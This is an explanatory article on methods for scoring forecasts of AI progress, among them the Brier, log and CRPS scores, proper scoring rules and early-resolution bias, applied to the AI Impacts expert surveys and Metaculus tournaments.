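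No curve can correct for how the survey worded its question. Researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median of 10 years. Others who were asked for the probability within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. If AI writes one within 10 years, the squared error is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.53 for the second. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that the second wording produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. A scorer should therefore report which wording produced the forecasts.

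### Two ways to score a curve

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$S = \ln p$$

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of *p*, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it has no lower limit. For a forecast of a date, *p* is the forecaster's probability density on the date the event happened.

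The log score distinguishes between small probabilities that look almost the same on the Brier score. The superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold got a Brier score of 0.95, hardly better than the 1.00 that 0.1% would have got. The log scores are −3.8 and −6.9. Metaculus uses log scores because one of its aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. But with log scores, one rash answer can ruin a long record. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity, so Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

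The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes every possible date *y* and compares the probability *F*(*y*) that the forecaster gave to arrival by then with what had happened by then. If the milestone arrives at *x*, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\big)^2\,dy$$

The term in bold is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards, so this is a Brier score summed over all dates, and a lower score is better.

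The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the CRPS also depends on how far the rest of the forecast was from it. *Scoring Rules* illustrates this with two forecasters who give the same probability to the number of goals a football match turns out to have. Their log scores are equal, but the one who gave more weight to numbers far from the result has a worse CRPS. Similarly, suppose an AI milestone arrives in 2025 and two people had each given that year a 20% chance. One split the rest evenly between 2024 and 2026, while the other put it all on 2035. Both have a log score of −1.6, but the first has a CRPS of 0.3 years and the second 6.4 years. The CRPS is usually the better choice for dates of AI milestones, because a forecast that is a year off is much more useful than one that is ten years off.

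The CRPS also has the same units as the forecast quantity, and for a single date stated with certainty it equals the gap between that date and the actual one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this allows a direct comparison between probabilistic forecasts and single-valued ones. The table applies the CRPS to the four forecasts from the start of this section, using the Python survey's answers as the range of dates. The milestone arrives after 5.5 years.

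| Forecast | How the scorer completes it | CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% within five years | The same chance every year | 2.0 |
| 10%, 50% and 90% after 3, 10 and 20 years | Straight lines, with the last 10% spread over years 20 to 30 | 3.0 |
| A median of ten years | All the probability on year 10 | 4.5 |
| A scenario in which it happens after four years | All the probability on year 4 | 1.5 |

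The survey's forecast scores worse when only its median is used, because the early part of its distribution allowed for an arrival like this one. Distance in years is still a fair way to score a median on its own, since forecasters do best on average by reporting their true median, but it isn't fair to a forecast of the most likely year, such as 2027 in *AI 2027*.

The scenario ranks first in the table, but it gives only one date, which may have been lucky. If the milestone had taken 15 years, the scenario would have been off by 11 years. Treating the date as certain also assumes a confidence that the scenario's writers may have disclaimed. Measuring how fast events moved relative to the scenario, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, avoids that assumption, but the result can't go in the same table as a Brier score or a CRPS.

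### Why honest reporting should score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if reporting anything else gives them a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, and so is the CRPS for any ordinary distribution of dates.

Many natural-looking scoring rules can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule under which the score is the probability given to whatever happened. Someone who forecasts whether a fair die will land on six should say 17%, which earns 0.72 on average under this rule, but saying 5% earns 0.80. The log score favors the honest forecast, which averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for saying 5%.

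An improper scoring rule ranks past forecasters wrongly even if they weren't trying to maximise a score, as hardly anyone who talked about AI in 2016 was. It places an overconfident forecaster above an honest one with the same knowledge.

Gneiting and Raftery showed how badly an improper scoring rule can mislead, using 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, each based on five computer simulations. The real errors were about one and a half times as large as the differences between the simulations suggested, so a good forecaster would have widened the ranges. Under four proper rules, including the log score and the CRPS, the forecasts that scored best widened the ranges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Under a rule like the one in the die example, which rewarded only the density at the observed value, the best-scoring forecasts shrank the ranges to a twentieth of their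 size.

Lists of hits and misses have a similar fault. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against using accuracy as the main measure. Accuracy counts any probability of at least 50% as a yes, so a forecaster who says 51% gets the same mark as one who says 99%.

A small change to a proper scoring rule can make it improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index, which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). It converts superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 on one benchmark into a more readable 70.6%. A reader questioned their claim that the index is strictly proper, and on a single question the reader was right. In that case, the index equals the probability given to the outcome, which is the faulty rule from the die example. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely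 can expect an index of 58% if they forecast 70%, but 70% if they forecast 100%. If the scorer averages the Brier scores of many questions before taking the square root, the benefit of exaggerating almost disappears.

### Forecasts made at different times

People who forecast later usually have better information. While AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open, OpenAI announced o3, and the best known score on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of the year was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Two equally skilled respondents could get very different scores because one answered a few weeks later. Some respondents seem to have based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on a score of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%.

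The simplest remedy is to compare only forecasts that were standing on the same day. Metaculus instead averages each forecaster's score over the whole time the question is open. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

This score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. In the site's example, a question is open for five days and resolves as yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Averaging across days gives more credit to people who were right early than to people who were right only at the end.

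### Questions of unequal difficulty

People can also improve a raw score by choosing easy questions. Paleka and colleagues give a more surprising example in which two forecasters answer the same questions. Half are coin tosses, and half concern rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% for every coin toss, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. The other says 5% for every rare event but is somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.10. The second has the better score because always saying 5% already scores 0.0475 on the rare events, which leaves little to gain from skill.

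ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people at forecasting, adjusts for difficulty. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that forecasters lose less for doing badly on hard questions and gain less for doing well on easy ones. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes the adjustment, question *i* has an estimated difficulty γ<sub>i</sub>, and the average difficulty is γ̄:

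$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.15. After adjustment, a Brier score of 0.25 on a question of difficulty 0.30 becomes 0.10, while a score of 0.05 on a question of difficulty 0.02 becomes 0.18. Lower scores are better, so the adjustment reverses the ranking of the two forecasts.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark's comparison of superforecasters with AI is extrapolated. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones. Good Judgment has a financial interest in superforecasters, but its objection is sound, because the adjustment for question difficulty depends on how accurately that difficulty is estimated.

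Comparing people only on questions they all answered is safer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this by subtracting the average Brier score for a question from each forecaster's score and dividing by the standard deviation. The Metaculus peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Peer scores on a question always add to zero, so they measure relative skill and can't show whether the whole group did well.

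Peer scores can also depend heavily on who answered which questions. In Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, one forecasting program ranked 40th among the programs but first when Metaculus compared each with a group of professionals on shared questions. Part of the reason was a question about a music award that the professionals had not answered. The program lost 383 points on it by giving the eventual winner a 1% chance when the median program gave 62%. Metaculus attributes such differences mostly to noise.

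### Better than what?

A skill score measures how much of the distance between a reference forecast and a perfect one the forecaster covered:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{S_{\text{forecast}} - S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A forecast's skill score can depend heavily on the reference it is compared with. AI Digest's forecasters missed the 2025 result on SWE-bench Verified (80.9%) by 7.1 points. Someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% would have missed by 30.9 points, which gives the forecasters a skill of 77%. Someone who expected no progress after o3 would have missed by only 9.2 points, and against that reference the forecasters' skill was 23%. The second comparison is more informative, because nobody following AI in early 2025 would have seriously considered 50%.

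Forecasting sites often use a uniform guess, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, as the reference because it needs no knowledge of the subject. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, about 70% of the final forecasts did better than a uniform guess, but that figure is weak evidence of how skilled the forecasters were.

For the sum of two dice, a uniform guess gives each of the eleven possible sums a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. A perfect forecaster, who knows the true odds, gives more than that to the sums from 5 to 9 and less to the other six. The dice land on one of those six a third of the time, and the uniform guess then gets the better log score, so the perfect forecaster beats it only 67% of the time. With a more predictable quantity, a poor forecaster could easily beat a uniform guess 90% of the time.

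Averaging the size of the advantage is better than counting wins, but the average is hard to interpret without knowing how large an advantage was possible. The perfect dice forecaster's log score is on average only 0.13 better than the uniform guess's, and nobody could do better without seeing the dice. For AI benchmarks, the uniform guess is too easy to beat, and a trend line would be a harder test.

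### Scoring before the deadline

The question "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before 2030, but it can resolve as no only when 2030 arrives. Until then, a list of resolved questions includes the milestones that came quickly but not the others. This makes progress look faster than it was, and the people who expected fast progress look more accurate than they were.

Metaculus illustrates the problem with 100 questions that each have a true 20% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over that time. One forecaster knows this and says 20% every time. An optimist says 50%. On average two events happen each year, and for nine years every settled question is a yes, so the optimist leads. Here is how the two compare in Brier scores:

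| What the scorer counts | Says 20% | Says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 questions settled after five years | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| All 100 questions, as forecasts for year 5 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| All 100 questions after ten years | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The second row assumes that each forecaster spread the probability evenly over the ten years, so a 20% chance within ten years becomes 10% within five, and 50% becomes 25%.

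One remedy is to fix a date and score only the questions due by then. In early 2026, a scorer would include every question with a deadline in 2025 and leave out a question about 2030, even if AI progress had already settled it. Metaculus did this when it compared programs with professional forecasters. The disadvantage is that results can take a long time. If every question had a deadline ten years away, the scorer would have nothing to report until then.

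Survival methods use the open questions sooner. Medical researchers developed them for studies that end while some patients are still alive, when all anyone knows about those patients is that they have survived so far. If *f* is the forecaster's probability density for the arrival date and *F* is the probability of arrival by a given date, the log score for the whole set is

$$\sum_{\text{arrived}} \ln f(t_i) \;+ \sum_{\text{not yet}} \ln\big(1 - F(\text{now})\big)$$

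In the example, the first forecaster averages −0.49 per question after five years and the optimist averages −0.56, so the right forecaster leads before the deadlines arrive. This method needs a full curve from every forecaster, so the choices about how to draw one have to be made again.

Without a correction for this problem, forecasters can also game the score. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. A forecaster could predict nearly 100% in the early years, when the only possible resolution is yes, and switch to a low figure near the end. Metaculus prevents this by assigning a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date.

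The bias also affects tests of AI forecasting systems on past questions. Paleka and colleagues illustrate it with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had settled early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another set, at least 10% had.

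Reversing a question doesn't remove the bias. "Will this benchmark still be unsolved in 2030?" can resolve early only as no, which again means fast progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used only numerical and yes-or-no questions to judge whether AI had moved faster than forecast, because questions about dates seemed too likely to be distorted in the same way by which ones had resolved.

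### When one surprise settles many questions

If thirty forecasts about AI all came true because reasoning models (which work through a problem in many steps before answering) turned out to work well, the forecaster may have been right about only one thing, so the thirty successes may be weak evidence of skill. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to move together, perhaps because they all reflect a general level of capability.

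If questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, *n* of them carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty questions with a correlation of 0.2 between them count as only 4.4 independent questions. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the count to about 12. Nobody has a good estimate of the correlation for AI questions. For groups of logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 1, 2 or 3, Metaculus uses a rule of thumb that gives each question in a group of *n* a weight of log₂(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Thirty such questions together count as 4.8. These weights are a matter of judgement, but so is treating every question as independent, which is usually worse. It can take hundreds of independent events to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one, so a single year of AI questions is rarely enough.

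Correlation between questions also affects who wins. Suppose that in late 2024 there was an even chance that reasoning models would succeed, and that the answers to 30 questions depended on it. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who answers 90% on every question gets either 0.01 or 0.81, which averages to a worse score of 0.41. But if several people gamble in each direction, one of them always wins. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

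People looking for whoever foresaw AI's progress are likely to pick the forecaster who scored best after a big surprise. That forecaster may have understood something others missed, or may have been too confident in a direction that happened to be right. The best way to tell is to check the same person's forecasts from another period, when the outcome depended on something else. An overconfident forecaster will probably have been confident and wrong in some of them.

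### Ranges that are too narrow

Some overconfidence is visible before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. At most half of the ranges could be right, whatever the outcome, even though anyone who was unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%".

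Many readers gave narrow ranges centered on different values. If one person says 20% to 50% and another says 80% to 95%, at least one of them will be wrong. If readers split evenly between two such ranges, at most half of their ranges can contain the result, but well-calibrated readers' ranges would contain it about 90% of the time on average. On another question, a few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion.

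The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend, penalizes both kinds of answer. For a range from *l* to *u* that should hold the true value *x* with probability 1 − α, it is the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss:

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } x \text{ to the range})$$

The interval score is the width of a forecaster's range plus 2/α times the distance by which the range misses the true value, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each point of a miss adds 20. Suppose the forecast is for the percentage of participants an AI system will beat, and the true value is 99%. A range of 0% to 100% scores 100, a range of 85% to 100% scores 15, and a range of 20% to 50% scores 30 + 20 × 49 = 1,010. A grader can score a range this way without inventing a full probability distribution for the forecaster, but the true value has to be known.

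AI Digest's forecasters did much better than Carlini's readers. On each question, between a third and two-fifths of them gave an optional range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 57.7% for AI companies' revenue. The survey supplied recent scores as a starting point, and people who volunteer a range may have thought harder about uncertainty than those who don't.

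But these percentages are shares of forecasters, and everyone who answered a question was scored against the same outcome. If the best score on SWE-bench Verified had been 95%, many of the same ranges would have missed it. Seven questions are too few to establish that the survey's forecasters were well calibrated. Carlini's result doesn't have this weakness, because it holds whatever happens in the contest.

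*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions relevant to how fast or how safely AI was developing. Half resolved on the faster or less safe side of Metaculus's combined forecast and half on the slower or safer side, so there was no sign of bias in either direction. But only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 500 times. They probably weren't independent, but a single surprise affecting many of them would have pushed most of the results the same way. Instead, the 14 results outside the middle half were split, with eight on the faster or less safe side and six on the other, which looks more like overconfidence.

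## One expert survey, scored more than once

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to winning at StarCraft, would be feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to try. In 2023 two people scored the answers, and both concluded that the researchers had done well. But AI Impacts had put the same questions to a new group of researchers in 2022, and by then the new group's answers already looked very inaccurate.

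### Two scorers in 2023

Levermore judged in February 2023 that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. He found that both bolder and more cautious forecasts would have scored worse. The score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ) with every date 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 with every date 1.5 times closer. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. The researchers therefore seem to have had a good sense of the overall pace.

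It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks AI would manage first. Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But a shuffle is an easy baseline to beat. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave every milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.216. The researchers' score before rounding was 0.2125, which is hardly better. On Levermore's figures, they gave an average of 30% to the milestones that were met and 17% to the others, so they had some idea of which would be met. But they gave only 10% to six of the ten that were.

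Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, used a simpler test. If the researchers' median dates were unbiased, AI should have reached about as many milestones before those dates as after them. He counted six early and six late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The years in his table give eight late milestones, but AI had reached three of them within a year of the median, and he may have counted two of those three as on time.

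By that table, Alexander and Levermore disagreed about only one milestone, a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander counted it as met in 2023, on the median date. Levermore had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. One on the whaling industry got 5 out of 9 from a history teacher, a solid pass. GPT-4 came out two weeks after Levermore published his scores, and he thought it probably met the criterion.

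Alexander's scoring was also inconsistent. In his table for the 2016 survey, he lists AI as reconstructing a scene from a new camera angle in 2021 and transcribing noisy speech as well as people in 2022. In his table for the 2022 survey, he lists both milestones as not yet met. If he had used the second table throughout, he would have counted four early milestones instead of six.

A count like Alexander's also depends on when someone makes it. All six of his early milestones had a median date of 2026. Nine others with the same median were still open in 2023, when it was too soon to count them as late. His even split could therefore have become lopsided three years later, even if none of his existing verdicts changed.

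### What one verdict is worth

Levermore's score is easy to take apart, because he rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. Six milestones at 10% were met and 18 were not. Seven stood at 50%, and the one at 90% was met:

$$\frac{6(0.81) + 18(0.01) + 7(0.25) + 1(0.01)}{32} = 0.2125$$

The six milestones that were given a 10% chance and were met account for more than two-thirds of the total. Each 10% milestone whose verdict changes from unmet to met adds 0.80/32, or 0.025, to the score.

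Levermore made that change soon after publishing. His score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about whether two milestones, StarCraft and explaining an AI's moves in a computer game, had been met. StarCraft had a forecast probability of 50%, so its squared error is 0.25 whether or not it was met. The whole difference therefore comes from the other milestone, which had a forecast probability of 10%.

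Two more changes would have reversed his conclusion. Counting the history essay as met would raise the score to 0.24. Both scorers also marked as unmet a milestone that required outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual test set, but the Atari console had hundreds of games, so the scorers had a reason to say no. If Levermore had counted both milestones as met, the score would have been 0.26, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

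Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 milestones had been met. If the forecast gave each doubtful milestone a 10% chance, its score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34. That range is much wider than the effect of moving every date by half, so his test of bolder and more cautious forecasts depends on which milestones he counted as met, including those he was unsure of. A scorer who counts more of the doubtful milestones as met will also usually give these researchers a worse score.

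### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts ran the survey again between June and August 2022, and 738 researchers responded. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers' median forecasts and none later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance that it would happen so soon.

No milestone in the 2022 survey could have been late when Alexander wrote in 2023, because the earliest median was 2024. The count of nine early and none late is therefore less damning than it sounds.

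The size of the errors is better evidence against the researchers. They expected AI to take until 2025 to write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images into classes, but Alexander dates both achievements to 2021. They expected it to take until 2027 to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but he dates that to 2019, when Pluribus beat professionals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 in the survey, whether or not AI had already managed it.

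These were partly trick questions. A respondent who sees a task on a list of future milestones may assume that some hard version of it remains unsolved. Poker did have such a version, because Pluribus never played under tournament conditions. But Alexander checked this explanation against five milestones that were still open when the survey closed. His judges ruled that ChatGPT, released less than four months later, met all five. The researchers' median forecasts had put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

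The 2022 group's forecast was much more accurate for one milestone, matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The median forecast was 2051 in the first survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90. The 2022 survey, which had seemed very inaccurate, was therefore off by about two years, while the first survey, which had seemed very accurate, was off by about 26.

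### The same distance whenever asked

Alexander thinks the contrast arose because the researchers weren't really forecasting dates. Many worked on one narrow part of AI and had never thought about these tasks, so they picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for something of medium difficulty. If the event happens in 2023, an answer of "six years" looks prescient if it was given in 2016 but foolish if it was given in 2022. He compares this with Platt's law, the old joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away.

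The 2016 and 2022 surveys offer a test of his theory. If people always place milestones the same number of years away, the median dates should have moved six years later between the surveys. If they give consistent dates and learn nothing new, the dates should not have changed. The typical median moved three years later, halfway between these two outcomes. Dates for 27 of the 32 milestones moved later, during six years in which AI made rapid progress.

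The five exceptions include three long-dated milestones whose median forecasts moved much earlier, among them the Putnam competition (by 24 years) and proving publishable theorems (by 29 years). Forecasts of human-level AI don't fit the theory either. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes that forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because it went from 45 years away to 37. *Thousands of AI Authors* describes it as one year earlier, because the date went from 2061 to 2060 (2059 in the preliminary analysis). Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes it sound as if experts changed their minds much more.

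Independent evidence suggests that many respondents were improvising. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how much they had previously thought about the timing of human-level AI, only 7.6% answered "a great deal". This also suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey, as people often worry they do, but it makes the medians harder to treat as considered expert judgement.

The answers depended heavily on wording. In 2016, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

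| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs and then think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Only the version about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Nobody knows how much each difference contributed to the gap. Sarma and colleagues list selection and framing among the known biases of expert surveys, but selection can't explain this gap, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random.

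Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, respondents who gave the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The 2061 figure from the first survey combines both kinds of answer, but Levermore quotes 2056, the median from people who gave years. If machines first become able to do every task and job in 2040, a scorer could report that the researchers' 2016 forecasts were 16, 21 or 98 years too late, depending on which figure they used.

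### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a median forecast of ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. If the researchers were well calibrated, AI should have reached seven or eight of them by then. Both scorers had counted six as met by 2023, going by Alexander's first table. The other nine are harder to judge.

| Milestone due in 2026 | Evidence | Verdict |
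|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record | Clearly met |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | Agent57 beat the standard human scores on 57 games in 2020 | Disputed |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | In a 2025 experiment, ordinary listeners took cloned voices for human about as often as real ones | Disputed |
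| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | An AI-generated song topped Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025 | Disputed |
| Compose a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human music | Disputed |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films | OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned from captioned audio but is weak in rare languages | Disputed |
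| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | Current AI agents can run simulated experiments and fit equations to the results | Disputed |
| Assemble any LEGO set | In 2025 robots from the company Generalist copied structures of a few bricks | Not shown |
| Play any computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | In 2025 DeepMind's SIMA 2 could carry out some tasks in games that were new to it | Not shown |

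The running milestone was clearly met, even though no robot raced the fastest humans over 5 km. At its half-marathon pace, the robot would cover that distance in about 12 minutes, and the human road record is 12 minutes 49 seconds. The survey's definition requires only that a laboratory could do it, so no race is needed.

Most of the disputes come from a few words in each milestone. The voice experiment used ordinary listeners, while the milestone requires an expert. A song needs far fewer sales to reach the download chart than the Top 40, but the milestone only requires one "good enough to reach" the Top 40, and a song might be that good without anyone promoting it. For working out a virtual world's equations, the survey's example was to experiment with a ball and write down Newton's laws. Any current language model has learned those laws from its training data, so passing that test would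 no longer show much.

Counting only the clear cases gives a total of 7 of 15, very close to what well-calibrated researchers would expect. Adding the six disputed milestones brings it to 13. If the milestones were independent, well-calibrated 50% forecasts would produce a total of 13 or more about once in 270 times, so this would be strong evidence that the researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. The Brier score is 0.25 either way, because every forecast was 50%.

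The number can still rise because the definition allows an extra year, so a robot that builds any LEGO set in spring 2027 would count. One of the six milestones counted in 2023 is doubtful, because it requires an explanation of a program's moves that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and an invented explanation could also feel that way.

### Old misses and early proofs

The other milestones change the verdict more. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought it at least 90% likely that five tasks still open in 2023 would be feasible by 2026: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The evidence on these is mixed. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing a voice bot for customers. The same month, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot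 folding towels, but the milestone requires a robot to fold as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee. AlphaStar never clearly beat the best StarCraft players, and it received data from the game rather than video of the screen.

The definition of "feasible" makes it hard to say that some of these milestones have not been met. Few leading laboratories have reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, but a scorer could reasonably think that one would succeed if it did. That argument is weaker for laundry, because several well-funded companies are trying to automate it.

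The researchers made the opposite mistake about mathematics. They gave the Putnam milestone a 10% chance by 2031. Their median for AI that routinely proves theorems publishable in top journals was 2066, the latest date on the list. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. That is routine, but people had posed these problems, and the milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems. If problems posed by people count, the median was 40 years too late. A strict scorer might instead wait until AI routinely proves theorems it came up with itself.

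We can use Levermore's rounding to rescore the full list after ten years. It now puts nineteen milestones at 50%, nine at 90% and four at 10%. Suppose that, of the four at 10%, the two mathematics milestones have been met and the other two (translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document, and writing a bestselling story) have not.

| Verdict on the five overdue tasks | Brier score for all 32 |
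|---|---|
| All five are feasible | 0.20 |
| None is feasible | 0.33 |
| For comparison: 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |

Perfectly calibrated researchers who gave these probabilities would expect a score of about 0.19. The survey therefore looks either nearly as good as it could be or clearly worse than coin tosses, depending on how one scores five tasks that few people have tested properly. The nineteen milestones at 50%, including all nine in the table, make no difference. Counting the theorem milestone as unmet would lower both scores by 0.025.

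A single score also hides the most informative result, which is that the researchers overestimated progress in robotics and game playing but greatly underestimated it in mathematics. Levermore had noticed part of this pattern in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing text and code but behind them in games and robotics.

### A problem of Millennium Prize rank

In 2023 AI Impacts added a survey milestone in which AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems and solves one without more help from people. Examples of such problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize for a solution. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the December 2024 repeat of the survey. According to Todd, the median date for the mathematics milestone was about 2054.

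In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. The researchers had expected a wait of about thirty years, and if the solution holds, it took less than two. This miss of about 28 years is smaller than the 40-year miss on publishable theorems in the 2016 survey, but it is much larger as a proportion, because the expected wait was about 17 times the real one, compared with about 5 times for the theorems. Alexander's theory also predicts this kind of answer, since thirty years is the distance in Platt's law.

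This target was easier than its usual description suggests, because AI had to solve only one problem and the list could include long-standing problems other than the seven. A generous scorer might therefore find an even earlier date, and the forecast doesn't look good on any reasonable reading.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked a similar question and got a more optimistic answer. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The panel's experts answered later, after AI had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and "substantially assist" is a lower bar. Either difference could explain the earlier date, so we can't conclude from the comparison that the panel had better judgement. Todd, who had followed AI mathematics closely, gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that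 estimate "woefully off".

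## What tournaments, panels and scenarios show

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave dates for loosely described tasks. Tournament and panel organisers usually ask about something easier to check, such as the best score on a named benchmark by a given day, and they write the resolution criteria before anyone answers. Several of these projects now have results. AI beat the benchmark forecasts in most of them, but their findings conflict on nearly everything else.

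### Early surprises on benchmarks

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with prize money. The answers were due between six months and more than six years later, and 69 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's combined forecasts were too low on benchmark scores and too high on computing power and the number of AI papers. They were also slightly too high on economic indicators, but chance could explain that.

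The 69 forecasts showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. If the organisers had asked only about benchmarks, people would cite the tournament as proof that forecasters were too pessimistic.

The tournament's main weakness is that some of the overestimated quantities have little to do with what AI can do. One measure of computing power came from a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences fall. The forecasters also did worse than is usual on Metaculus, with an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site (a uniform guess scores 0). But the questions may have been harder, and many closed more than a year before the answer was known.

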